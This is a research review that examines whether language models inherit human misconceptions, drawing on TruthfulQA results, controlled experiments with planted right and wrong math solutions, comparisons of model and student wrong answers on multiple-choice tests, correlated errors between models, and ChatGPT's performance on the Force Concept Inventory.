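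The researchers tried their first questions on the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and dropped the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then used that experience to write 380 more, without testing them on the model. In the main test, models wrote their answers at temperature 0, and the researchers judged whether each one was true and whether it was informative. An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "I have no comment" counted. GPT-3 scored as follows with a standard question-answering prompt.

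| GPT-3 parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37% | 73% | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 32% | 86% | 19% |
| 6.7 billion | 24% | 96% | 19% |
| 175 billion | 20% | 98% | 18% |

The first column shows the fall in true answers that made the paper well known. The last column, which counts only true answers that are also useful, doesn't fall, because many of the small model's true answers were empty. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered only that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. On balance, the larger models gave false answers where the smaller ones had been evasive, and gave about as many useful true answers.

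The larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version of the test, where they could not decline to answer. GPT-J, an openly available model with 6 billion parameters, scored 12 points lower than a related model with 125 million. None of the models did significantly better than guessing.

On TruthfulQA, one person with internet access and about two minutes per question gave true answers to 94% of the questions, and answers that were both true and informative to 87%. The most truthful model, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, gave 58% true answers, but only 21% of its answers were both true and informative. One person's score doesn't measure how many people believe each falsehood, so TruthfulQA cannot show whether models make errors in the same proportions as people do.

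Choosing questions that GPT-3 got wrong was bound to lower its score. On the questions that Lin and colleagues had not tested on it beforehand, the largest GPT-3 had a somewhat higher average truth score, 0.28 instead of 0.21, but the smallest still scored higher, at 0.38. Larger models in GPT-J's family also scored lower than smaller ones, although the researchers had not selected any questions against them. When the researchers changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia, larger models did better. Odd phrasing therefore doesn't explain the result, and imitation is the most plausible explanation for the models of 2021.

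### What became of the trend

The trend had begun to reverse by the time Lin and colleagues added an appendix on newer models. On the multiple-choice questions, scores rose again among the largest versions of Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model whose training text DeepMind had filtered more heavily for high-quality and scientific sources. The same happened with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human preferences, and with an Anthropic model trained to behave as if it had been prompted to be helpful and honest. Without that training, larger versions of the Anthropic model still scored worse than smaller ones.

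Gopher is the most informative of the three because it had only imitation training. Its improvement fits the argument that a model trained to imitate text does better when knowledgeable people wrote more of that text. But Gopher was also larger than GPT-3, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of text and size. The gains looked slow at the time. Lin and colleagues extended InstructGPT's trend line and calculated that a model with 10²⁰ parameters would score only 48%, though they expected faster progress in practice.

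Inverse scaling also has causes other than inherited falsehoods. For *Inverse Scaling* (2023), McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues ran a public contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. They received 99 entries, gave prizes to 11, and sorted the winners by probable cause. They attributed only one to "unwanted imitation", in which models copy undesirable patterns in their training text. That task tests an inference called *modus tollens*: if rain always wets the street and the street is dry, then it hasn't rained. Even this is doubtful evidence of a human misconception, because paid workers agreed with the correct answers on 98.8% of the examples they checked. Larger models did worse on another winning task because they corrected a spelling mistake that the prompt had told them to copy.

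The prizes don't measure how common each cause is, because contestants chose what to submit. Several of the trends reversed when researchers tested PaLM, a larger model from Google. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that even the direction of a trend among small models may not hold for larger ones.

In 2021, models scored at about the level of guessing on TruthfulQA, but newer models do much better. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gave multiple-choice versions of twelve tests to ten post-trained models from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini 2.5 and Command R families, which averaged about 77% on TruthfulQA. The 2021 models were scored differently, by the probability they gave to each option, but the improvement is too large to come only from the change in scoring.

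The models may have improved because they had seen the answers. Balepur and colleagues searched the web for each question together with its correct answer and found 47% of the TruthfulQA items online in the same or nearly the same form. The models scored 76% on those items and 78% on the rest. If memorised answers had produced most of the gains, the models would probably have done better on the leaked items. However, the search method weakens this comparison. The items it flagged had usually leaked, but it missed many others. Some of the items it didn't flag had therefore leaked too, which would hide part of any advantage from memorisation.

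TruthfulQA has other faults. In the original multiple-choice version, a test-taker could often find the answer by looking for the odd one out. Lin and colleagues released a two-option version in 2025, and recent models come close to the human score on it, according to *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026). But Namjoo and colleagues also trained a simple statistical classifier on six features of the answers' style, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without seeing the questions, it picked the true answer 68.9% of the time. Negation helped it most, because the questions are about common false beliefs and the true answer is often a denial.

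A model could therefore gain points on TruthfulQA just by denying whatever a question suggests. To test how much such a habit could hurt accuracy, Namjoo and colleagues had a language model write 131 new pairs of answers in which the true answer was a plain positive statement and the false one had the negations and hedges. A second model and a person checked the pairs. The style classifier got every pair wrong. A classifier trained on the full TruthfulQA using the internal representations of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model got 27% right. When trained on a subset of 476 pairs with most of the style differences removed, it got 45% right. These classifiers are built on small models, and chatbots may depend much less on style.

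Balepur and colleagues found less reason to worry about strong models. These models could often choose the correct answer from the options alone, but in most of those cases they could also work out the question. Counting only the items that models solved without reconstructing the question reduced the share of suspicious items from 83% to 6%. A model that had memorised TruthfulQA could also reconstruct its questions, so this doesn't settle the matter. Nearly all the items broke at least two of educators' rules for writing clear questions, and the models scored 93% on the few that did not, so some of their remaining errors may come from poor wording rather than misconceptions.

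The old finding that larger models repeat more falsehoods no longer holds for current chatbots. But the recent comparison cannot isolate the effect of imitation on errors, because all ten models had been through post-training and nobody outside the companies knows how often each falsehood appeared in their training text. Researchers would have to control the training text to measure that effect.

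### Every problem once right and once wrong

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematics problems covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared twice in the same format, once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one. Nothing in the text indicated which solution was correct.

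The errors were random in one version of the text, while in the other a single false rule produced all the errors for each type of problem. For example, the problem "Expand and simplify 3 × (2x + 5) − 4x" has the answer 2x + 15. A random error might change the last step and give 2x + 11. A consistent rule might multiply only the first term in the bracket, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c, giving 2x + 5. Researchers have documented the same mistake in schoolchildren. The random errors resemble slips, and the consistent errors resemble a misconception that half of all writers share. The consistent version is a harder test, which the experiments on simulated authors with random errors did not include.

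Measuring which solution a model prefers is less simple than it looks. Suppose a problem has four possible wrong answers, and a model gives 50% to the right answer and 12.5% to each wrong one. It has copied the text's even split between right and wrong. Yet a comparison of the right answer with any one of the wrong answers gives 50 against 12.5, as if the model preferred the truth by four to one. Krestnikov's measure therefore adds up all the wrong answers that the program generating the errors could have produced:

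share = *P*(correct) / (*P*(correct) + Σᵢ *P*(wrongᵢ))

A model that only copies the frequencies in the text scores exactly 50%, no matter how many forms the errors can take. The table gives the share for four model sizes, each averaged over four training runs. The last two columns show how often the models answered correctly when they generated solutions by always choosing the most probable next token.

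| Parameters | Share against random errors | Share against a consistent rule | Generated accuracy, random errors | Generated accuracy, consistent rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% | 31.1% | 20.8% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% | 46.7% | 31.7% |
| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% | 50.5% | 36.1% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% | 52.8% | 35.5% |

At 86 million parameters, imitation training gave correct solutions a modest advantage over random errors but none over errors that followed a consistent rule. Correct solutions received 59.0% of the probability when the errors were random, nine points more than copying would give, and 48.8% when the errors followed the rule. The wrong solutions in the consistent-rule version were slightly shorter, and shorter text tends to be more probable, but the correct share was still only 49.3% on problems where both solutions had the same length.

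Small models' low figures against random errors partly reflect poor learning. When Krestnikov trained models on similar problems with no errors in the text, the smallest still gave more than a third of the probability to wrong answers it had never seen, while the largest gave them 0.3%. On a second set of problems, which mixed right and wrong solutions without pairing them, the correct share was 59.4% at 86 million parameters, and correct solutions already had an advantage at 12 million.

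The two groups differ more in the solutions they generate, with 52.8% correct for the models trained on random errors and 35.5% for the others. Taking the most probable token each time works like the vote described earlier, since the correct token wins more easily when errors are spread over many alternatives than when they agree on one. The gap therefore overstates how much the models' probabilities favour the truth, though it fairly reflects what a user would see at low temperature. Neither group did well on multi-step arithmetic. The gap was widest on factoring, where the models trained on random errors solved 70% of problems and the others 38%.

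Right and wrong answers are rarely equally common in real text. When consistent errors made up 60% of the solutions, the smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs, and at 80% it did so in 90% of pairs. Each problem had only one wrong answer here, so comparing pairs is fair.

When the errors were random, by contrast, models gave the correct solution more probability than its share of the training text. Krestnikov trained models of 86 million parameters on text with one, two or four different wrong solutions for every correct one. The correct solution made up 50%, 33% and 20% of the solutions in the text, but the models gave it 56%, 45% and 36% of the probability. At low temperature, 36% can easily be enough for a model to answer correctly most of the time, because the other 64% is divided among four different errors.

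### Why consistent errors last

An earlier version of Krestnikov's paper explained these results by compression. One false rule can be stated about as briefly as the true one, while random errors have to be memorised one by one. If training favoured shorter descriptions, models should prefer the truth more strongly when the competing system of errors is more complicated. Krestnikov ran two experiments to show this but later withdrew the claim because the effect disappeared with better measurement.

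In the first experiment, the wrong solutions in the text followed false rules picked at random from a set of one to ten for each type of problem. Going from one rule to two raised the model's preference for the truth from 47% to 79% of pairs, but only because the second rule divided the probability of the wrong answers between two forms. The correct solution's share of the probability against all the wrong ones combined stayed at 48%, and with ten rules it was 39%.

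The second experiment produced wrong answers with a single rule, which added a number from a fixed table to a product. Lengthening the table from 1 entry to 64 made the rule harder to describe. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share rose from 56% to 72% when measured against only the wrong answer in the text, but did not rise when measured against all the answers the rule could have given. Models that had not learned the table were spreading their probability across the answers its entries could produce, which left less for the one in the text.

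Two more claims from the first version failed. Consistent errors had seemed to do better than the truth, but that was because their solutions were shorter. The preference for truth over random errors had seemed to hold at every size, but it did so only in comparisons with a single wrong answer. The paper's title still mentions compression, although Krestnikov now treats it as the idea behind the experiments and says the experiments did not measure it.

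The table experiment also produced an exception to the main result, showing that a consistent error doesn't always survive at full strength. With only one entry in the table, the rule always added the same number to the first product in a problem. Although this error was completely consistent, the largest model gave the correct solution 56% of the probability, and the smallest gave it 63%. The rule changed only one multiplication and left the rest of the solution correct, but Krestnikov has no tested explanation of why that should matter.

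Whether a model can predict an error may matter more than how simple the rule behind it is. People who believe in impetus apply it to a ball thrown upward but not to one dropped from a window, so a reader can learn when to expect the error. Krestnikov tested an arithmetic version. The text again added a number from a ten-entry table to each product, and the last digit of one of the numbers in the problem determined which entry was added. If the entry for 7 is 3, for example, 12 × 7 always comes out as 87, and other problems in which that digit is 7 are also wrong by 3.

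Other texts, used for comparison, had wrong answers that were harder to predict. For this test, Krestnikov trained larger models of a more recent design, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, and gave them new problems. Copying would have given the correct answer a share of 50 to 51.3%.

| How the text chose its wrong answer | Share of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| At random | 54.5–56.8% |
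| From all the numbers in the problem, a pattern the models never learned | 53.2–56.1% |
| From two or three digits (only the two smallest models) | 47.6–49.2% |
| From one digit, a pattern the models could learn | 43.1–44.7% |
| One consistent rule | 49.3–50.7% |

The main contrast therefore held in models about 36 times larger than those in the first experiment. The models shifted some probability from unpredictable errors to the truth, but none from errors that followed one consistent rule. Model size may not be the only condition, however, since a 413-million-parameter model with the older design reached only 51.2% against random errors.

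When models could learn which wrong answer to expect, the correct answer received less than half of the probability, but only because other wrong answers from the same family also took a share. The correct answer was still more probable than the particular wrong answer used in the text. In the model with 474 million parameters, it had about 65% of the probability between the two. The models may have moved towards the false system, or they may have become less certain of the arithmetic. The two texts contained different problems, and Krestnikov had deleted the models before anyone could check which explanation was right.

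### From small corpora to the web

Such experiments are useful because the researcher wrote all the training data. A newly trained model has no earlier knowledge of algebra, right and wrong solutions look alike, and their frequencies are known. If the correct solution still gains probability, something about the errors or the way the model learns must be the cause. No one can make that argument about a commercial model trained on the web.

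The share measure is hard to use on ordinary prose. Krestnikov tried it on Wikipedia paragraphs with one name replaced by another of the same kind. Each name had about 2,800 possible replacements. A model trained on unaltered paragraphs should have given the right name nearly all the probability, but an 86-million-parameter model gave it only 5.6%, because so many alternatives each received a little. A free answer about a thrown ball can take far more than 2,800 forms.

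Krestnikov had more success with a simpler test on Wikipedia, replacing names consistently so that every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo", and mixing the altered paragraphs equally with the originals. Models trained on this mix preferred the true paragraph in 46 to 49% of pairs. They did not favor the truth over a consistent falsehood in natural prose either, at least when the two were equally common and no other text contradicted the falsehood.

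Other text on the web usually contradicts a misconception. For example, the belief that motion needs a push conflicts with what people write about satellites, air hockey and spacecraft. Krestnikov found that models preferred the correct solution in 60 to 71% of pairs when the problems included steps that checked a wrong answer against a different kind of calculation, compared with 47 to 51% without the checks. This is only weak evidence that contradictions help, because it comes only from the pairwise measure and the effect was weaker in larger models.

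Web text also contains clues about who is writing, and a model can use them to learn which writers make an error. Krestnikov's experiments removed those clues by giving right and wrong solutions the same format.

Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger and go through post-training. But in those models too, better imitation will not by itself remove an error that people share.

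### Training on students' error rules

Some researchers want models that make students' mistakes, for practising tutoring or testing teaching software. They train a capable model further on wrong solutions, where the wrong rule is far more common than it is on the web. In *LLM-based Cognitive Models of Students with Misconceptions*, Sonkar, Chen and colleagues (2024) built a program that writes solutions to 16 types of linear equation and can insert any of about 20 errors from studies of secondary school pupils. They first trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on correct solutions until it solved at least 90% of problems, then trained a separate copy on each error.

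Some documented human errors are much harder for a model to learn than others. After 800 examples, the model replaced multiplication with addition, turning 3(x + 2) into 3 + (x + 2), on about 90% of the problems where this error could occur. It learned to leave out the final division, turning 4x = 12 into x = 12, on 95% of problems after only 100 examples. Another error, in which pupils multiply twice by the number in front of a bracket that contains a product, reached only 9% after 3,200 examples.

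Training on one error also damaged unrelated skills. As the number of examples of the addition error rose from 100 to 3,200, accuracy fell from 64% to 20% on types of problem where the error could not occur. A real student with this misconception would still solve most of those problems. Sonkar and colleagues largely repaired the damage by mixing in correct solutions. One correct example for every four wrong ones raised overall accuracy from 23% to 87%, while the model still made the intended error more than 90% of the time.

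Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated these experiments with Llama and two smaller models in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* and found the same pattern. They say that models apply the error to problems where it doesn't belong. That may be part of the explanation, but the accuracy scores measure only how many correct answers were lost, not what replaced them. In the 2024 experiments, training on 100 examples of the addition error cut overall accuracy from above 90% to 54%, although the model made that error in fewer than 1% of the cases where it could. Most of the early drop must therefore have come from other mistakes. A model that becomes less accurate after training on students' work has not necessarily acquired their misconceptions.

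The models did better when taught ten errors at once. With 100 to 800 examples of each, they learned to reproduce the errors, and their accuracy when asked for correct solutions rose from 93% to 98%. Liu and colleagues suggest that seeing several kinds of error helps a model tell right from wrong, though they did not test this explanation. Web text resembles the second experiment more than the first, because it contains many misconceptions alongside correct explanations. A base model could plausibly learn many human errors this way without giving them as its usual answers, and still solve problems correctly when the context calls for it.

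With 80 examples of each of the ten errors, the models reproduced only one reliably. The form of the examples mattered even more than their number. When Liu and colleagues removed the intermediate steps and kept only the wrong final answers, the models made the intended error less than 30% of the time, even after 1,600 examples of a single error. For three of the errors, the rate was below 1%.

Liu and colleagues conclude that a final answer doesn't show where the mistake occurred. Another possibility is that the models could not do the whole calculation, correct or faulty, without writing it down. Either way, wrong answers alone are a poor way to teach the rule that produced them, so models would inherit procedural errors in algebra less easily from answer keys and test results than from pupils' written work. False beliefs about motion may be easier to inherit, because people can state the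 faulty reasoning in a sentence, for example that a ball keeps rising because the force of the throw is still in it.

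## Wrong answers on multiple-choice tests: models and students compared

Experiments with planted errors show what a model can inherit from its training text. To find out what ordinary models have inherited, researchers need questions that many students have answered, with a record of the wrong options they chose. Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk used 3,202 such questions in six subjects, each with one correct answer and three wrong options. They tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from two openly available families, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

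### Letters and answer texts

The researchers scored the options in two ways. In the letter format, the prompt contains the question and all four options, labelled A to D, and they compared the probabilities the model gives to the four letters as the next token. In the text format, the prompt contains only the question, and they calculated how probable the wording of each answer is as a continuation. For both formats, they measured how closely the model's probabilities correlated with the shares of students choosing the options. They also calculated an "alignment score", which is how often a model's wrong answer was the most common wrong answer among students.

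| | Letter format | Text format |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with students' shares | 0.28–0.37 | 0.13–0.18 |
| Alignment score | 49–59% | 39–44% |

The text format is closer to imitation training, because it favors whatever people tend to write after a question. If models had simply stored how often people give each wrong answer, their errors should resemble students' errors at least as clearly in this format as in the letter format, but the resemblance is much weaker. However, the text format is also noisier, because a long answer or one in unusual notation gets a low probability however tempting its content is. In the letter format, the model can compare the options, as a student does.

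### How high a match should be

When models erred, they all picked the students' most common wrong answer more often than the 33% expected from blind choice, but students also favor some wrong answers over others. In an example from Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 30%, 20% and 15% of students pick the three distractors. The most common distractor therefore accounts for 30 of every 65 wrong answers, so a randomly drawn student who erred would have picked it 46% of the time. For the invented class and the thrown ball, the figure would be 64%.

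The proper benchmark is the share of erring students who chose the most popular wrong answer, averaged over the questions that a model missed. If that average were about 46%, models in the letter format would choose the most popular error slightly more often than erring students do. That would mean the models favor the most popular error rather than copy the students' distribution of errors.

If a model always gives the option it finds most probable, a perfect copy of the students would choose their most common wrong answer every time it erred, for a score of 100%. Scores of 49 to 59% are what we would expect if a model chose that answer on about 24 to 39% of the questions it missed and picked a wrong answer at random on the rest. In the text format, the same calculation gives only 9 to 16%.

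The model with 72 billion parameters missed 435 questions, or about 14%, while students answered wrongly about 40% of the time. Even with the highest alignment score, it would have given the students' most common wrong answer on only about 257 questions, 8% of the test. The 435 questions are also unlikely to be typical. A strong model may well fail mainly on questions with one unusually tempting wrong answer, where students' errors would also be more concentrated. The benchmark for this model could therefore be well above 46%.

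### Matching the whole distribution

Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, compared the shares for all four answer options at once. They gave 18 post-trained models 504 questions from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English and 549 questions on reading, US history and economics from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the US national school assessment. They asked each question four times, with each option appearing once in each position, to cancel out any preference for a position.

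The larger models put almost all their probability on one option, so the researchers adjusted the temperature separately for each model and group of questions to bring the model's shares as close as possible to the students'. They did this on the same questions they used for the final comparison, which made a close match more likely.

Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that ignored the questions, giving the correct answer the same probability every time and splitting the rest evenly among the distractors. Only a few very large models did significantly better than this baseline, and only on the easiest level of the Cambridge questions. The researchers conclude that models are bad at predicting which distractors will attract people. Their measure of distance also includes the correct answer, so part of the failure may come from poor predictions of which questions students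 find hard.

This is compatible with the alignment scores. A weak tendency towards the most common wrong answer is enough to beat random guessing, but it may be too unreliable to improve on an even split. The subjects also differ. History and reading probably involve fewer consistent wrong rules than algebra or mechanics.

Säuberli and colleagues also tested base models, and the results were very similar, if anything slightly less like the students'. The base models did not have the students' pattern of errors in these subjects, so post-training could not have removed such a pattern after the models learned it through imitation training.

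### Tempting wording

A wrong answer might attract both students and models because it sounds right, even if neither holds a false belief. There is some evidence that wording affects both. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) reports that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could raise or lower the accuracy of people and models together. In *From Test-taking to Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025), models including GPT-5 and Claude judged wrong answers to English test questions, each accompanied by a plausible rationale. They did much worse with these than with the correct answers, especially when a wrong answer was partly true.

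Models' wrong choices follow patterns. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) analyzed 189 models on 31,554 questions and found that a model's choice of wrong answer provided information that its score did not. Some of these patterns have nothing to do with content. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) examined 24 models and found that the largest pattern in their errors, apart from overall skill, was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter. This pattern depended mainly on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk also used. A letter preference would usually push a model's alignment score towards 33%, so it is more likely to have hidden a resemblance to students than to have created one.

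Questions without answer options are better for telling whether an error comes from a wrong rule or from the wording of an option. *FoundationalASSIST* (Worden, Heffernan and colleagues, 2026) published 1.7 million answers by 5,000 US pupils to school mathematics problems, including about 1.2 million that the pupils wrote themselves. One problem, which had no options, asks how many batches of spice mix 9 cups of chili powder will make if each batch takes ¾ cup. The answer is 12, but one pupil wrote 27, which is 9 × 3 with the 4 left out. If a model also produced 27, and made the corresponding error with other fractions, a shared procedure would explain this much better than a shared preference for certain wording.

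### Solving the question first

The studies by Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk and by Säuberli and colleagues measured immediate answers, but current models often write out their reasoning first. *Can Large Language Models Recognize and Respond to Student Misconceptions?* (Smart, Bos and Bos, 2024) compared the two ways of answering on 388 NAEP questions in mathematics and science. With a minimal prompt, models often chose the same wrong answers as students. The overlap was smaller with a chain-of-thought prompt.

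The change in accuracy suggests two reasons for this. On mathematics questions for the last year of school, where students scored 53%, GPT-4 improved from 57% to 93%, which removed most of the errors it could have shared with them. The smallest Llama model fell from 46% to 34% on the same questions, apparently because writing out the steps gave it more opportunities to make mistakes of its own. Either change would reduce the overlap. These models are now several generations old, but results from immediate answers probably still overstate how often users of reasoning models will see a typical student error.

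Models can still produce students' errors on request. An early study, *Exploring Automated Distractor Generation for Math Multiple-choice Questions via Large Language Models* (2024), found that models wrote mathematically valid distractors (wrong answer options) but did not fully capture the errors real students commonly make. Zengaffinen, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Model Incorrect Student Reasoning?*, examined how two newer models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, come up with distractors. They gave the models 429 school mathematics questions and asked for three distractors each, without instructions on how to produce them.

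To write a distractor (a wrong answer option) for a question on simplifying (6 + 9*m*)/3, a model would typically work out the correct answer, 2 + 3*m*, note that some pupils divide only the first term, and offer 2 + 9*m*. DeepSeek wrote a full correct solution before proposing any distractors in 92.5% of the cases examined, and GLM did so in 97.8%. In about three quarters of those cases, the model then went back and introduced an error at a particular step. The models seldom made only a superficial change to the correct answer, such as changing a sign.

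When the models replied without reasoning, 34% of DeepSeek's distractors and 42% of GLM's matched the ones experts had written. With reasoning, both reached 52%. Telling DeepSeek the correct answer raised its figure to 56%. Written reasoning therefore brought the models closer to typical errors when they were asked to produce wrong answers, whereas in the NAEP study, which asked for correct answers, it had moved models away from those errors. A model that starts from the correct solution may be imitating mistakes it does not share.

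The wrong options that experts write only approximate what students choose, and a model that can invent a plausible error may not predict how popular it is. Worden and colleagues asked four models which wrong option pupils had chosen most often. The best accuracy was 47.9%, compared with 35.8% for guessing, so the models could recognize some common misconceptions. But they were systematically wrong about which errors pupils rarely make, scoring about 15 points below guessing when asked for the least popular option. Models also explain errors better than they predict them. In the study by Smart and colleagues, GPT-4's explanations of frequent wrong answers agreed at least partly with an experienced science teacher's in 81% of cases.

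### Errors that models share with each other

If human misconceptions were the main source of models' errors, a model's wrong answers should resemble students' about as much as they resemble another model's. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured the resemblance between models. They compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 four-option questions. When two models both missed a question, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% expected by chance. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company or with the same design. It was also higher between more accurate models, even after the researchers controlled for company and design.

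The 60% is not directly comparable with the alignment scores of 49 to 59%, because matching a single model is different from matching a whole class. Suppose again that the three distractors attract 30%, 20% and 15% of students. Two randomly chosen students who both err will give the same wrong answer only 36% of the time (0.46² + 0.31² + 0.23²). No model can agree with a random erring student more than 46% of the time, the rate it would reach by always choosing the most popular distractor. If a model chose that distractor in 54% of its errors and the other two equally often, it would agree with an erring student 37% of the time, about as often as another erring student would. Two models can agree 60% of the time partly because each concentrates on fewer answers than a class of students does.

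Models seem to err more alike than people do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini estimated probabilities for 568 questions about future events, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research with different questions.

A direct comparison requires models and students to answer the same questions. Säuberli and colleagues compared their chances of answering correctly and found the models much more similar to each other than to students. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* reports that when over 20 models estimated how hard questions were, they agreed with each other more than with the students' results. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, more than 90% of the models solved 70% of those in the hardest third for people. Across four tests,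 at most 1.3% of the questions were easy for people but too hard for most models. But Tufino and colleagues found that an artifact in the translation caused GPT-5.2 to be wrong in 97% of runs on a question that 87% of students got right.

Those comparisons concern which questions are hard. A model could struggle with different questions than students do and still make human errors on the ones it gets wrong. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) offers some support for this. It reconstructed the faulty rules behind people's and models' wrong answers to grid puzzles and sorted the rules into seven categories. The models' errors fell into these categories in proportions similar to people's, although the order of the material affected models less consistently than it affected people. This is a looser match than choosing the same distractor, because two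 solvers can make the same general kind of error and still give different wrong answers.

### Why models agree when they are wrong

Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so a measure of shared errors has to allow for accuracy. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use

κ = (*a* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

where *a* is the probability that answers drawn from the two models coincide and *e* is the probability expected if the models were independent. On four-option questions, two independent models that are each right 80% of the time should agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 × ⅓, or about 65%. If they actually agree 75% of the time, κ is 0.28. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, and κ rose with accuracy. The trend was stronger among models that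 had been through instruction training, so shared human text is probably not the whole explanation.

In this formula, independent models spread their errors evenly over the distractors. If one distractor attracts nearly all models, κ will be positive even for two models with nothing special in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore sets a baseline for each question from how often the remaining models' wrong answers coincide. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) keeps how often each model gives each wrong answer letter but shuffles the answers among questions. With this method, the overlap between GPT-4.1 and one of the Claude models was no longer statistically significant, but the two had missed only 12 of the same questions.

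Shared errors beyond what chance would produce have several possible explanations. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested models on rough numerical estimates and found that different models tended to err on the same questions and in the same direction. The paper lists knowledge learned from similar text, the way the questions were built, and mistakes in the answer key as possible causes. An audit flagged 5.5% of the questions for possible mistakes in the key, but removing them changed the models' average shared error by only about 5%, so faulty keys were not the main cause there. They could matter more for the strongest models on easier tests, because a model that misses very few questions may miss mostly those with a wrong key.

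Models that learned from the same web pages could share human errors with each other and still match students poorly, because the mix of mistakes online differs from the mix on a class's answer sheets. Models could also acquire shared errors in post-training or by learning from one another's output. Neither the 60% agreement between models nor its rise with accuracy can distinguish between these explanations.

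Polling several models does not remove the errors they share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models chose the right answer, but a majority vote got only 84.3% right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

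## Errors in mechanics

Across many school subjects, models' wrong answers only weakly resemble students'. If the resemblance is strong anywhere, it should be in mechanics, where a few misconceptions account for a large share of students' errors.

### What the Force Concept Inventory tests

David Hestenes, Malcolm Wells and Gregg Swackhamer published the Force Concept Inventory in 1992. It has 30 questions about situations such as a ball on a string or an elevator on a cable, and none requires a calculation. Each question has one right answer and four wrong ones. Physics teachers try to keep the questions and answers off the open web so that the test stays useful.

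Many of the wrong options reflect a belief in impetus, and others reflect the belief that a moving object must have a force acting on it in its direction of motion. An answer alone often doesn't show which belief a student holds. For example, a student who says that a fading upward force acts on the thrown ball could hold either, though Wells and colleagues group that answer with others that imply motion needs a force. Some questions involve two objects that push on each other. The two forces are always equal by Newton's third law, but many students think the heavier or more active object pushes harder. Students may also believe that the latest push alone determines an object's direction, regardless of its earlier motion.

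Maries and Singh recorded how often students in Pittsburgh made each kind of error before and after a course. The table shows two examples.

| Error | Algebra-based, before | Algebra-based, after | Calculus-based, before | Calculus-based, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A truck that hits a car pushes harder than the car does | 73% | 39% | 59% | 23% |
| The cable of an elevator rising at constant speed pulls harder than gravity | 60% | 62% | 63% | 46% |

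An elevator at constant speed isn't accelerating, so the cable's pull must equal gravity. In the algebra-based course, teaching nearly halved the error about the truck but did not reduce the one about the elevator. At the university that Wells and colleagues studied, students who had taken a calculus-based course still thought the heavier or more active object exerted the greater force in about a third of their answers to three questions on paired forces.

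### ChatGPT in early 2023

In *Could an Artificial-Intelligence agent pass an introductory physics course?*, Kortemeyer (2023) gave the whole inventory to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. It accepted only text, so Kortemeyer described the diagrams in words, as one would for a blind student. ChatGPT got 18 of the 30 questions right. Physics education researchers treat that score, 60%, as the point where a student has begun to think in Newtonian terms.

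Several of the 12 errors resembled common human misconceptions. When a sliding puck was kicked from the side, ChatGPT answered that it would move in the direction of the kick, ignoring its earlier motion. It made the same mistake about the puck's speed and about a drifting rocket that fires its engine sideways. It also answered that the rocket would return to its original motion once the engine stopped. Kortemeyer relates these four errors to impetus, but the classification that Wells and colleagues use puts three of them under the belief that the latest force determines the motion. All four answers follow from the rule that an object moves in the direction of the current force and resumes its old motion when the force ends.

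That would be a misconception in the strict sense if ChatGPT had applied the rule consistently, but other runs suggest that it didn't. Wheeler, Scherr and Lovitt's *ChatGPT Reflects Student Misconceptions* quotes one answer that adds the two speeds as plain numbers to find the puck's speed, and another in which the puck follows a curve.

ChatGPT was also inconsistent about active objects. In Kortemeyer's test, it wrongly answered that a student who pushes another exerts the greater force, and that someone pushing a box at constant speed must push with a force greater than the resistance. But it correctly answered the questions about the truck and the elevator, which test much the same ideas.

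To check whether ChatGPT had memorised the test, Kortemeyer gave the last question a new setting and reordered its options. ChatGPT still chose the correct answer, so it wasn't relying on the original wording or answer letter for that question, but this is weak evidence about the other 29.

ChatGPT's score was similar to a student's, but the questions it missed were not especially hard for students. It correctly answered five of the six questions that were hardest for the Pittsburgh students who had completed the algebra-based course. Those students averaged 52% on the questions ChatGPT got right and 49% on the ones it missed.

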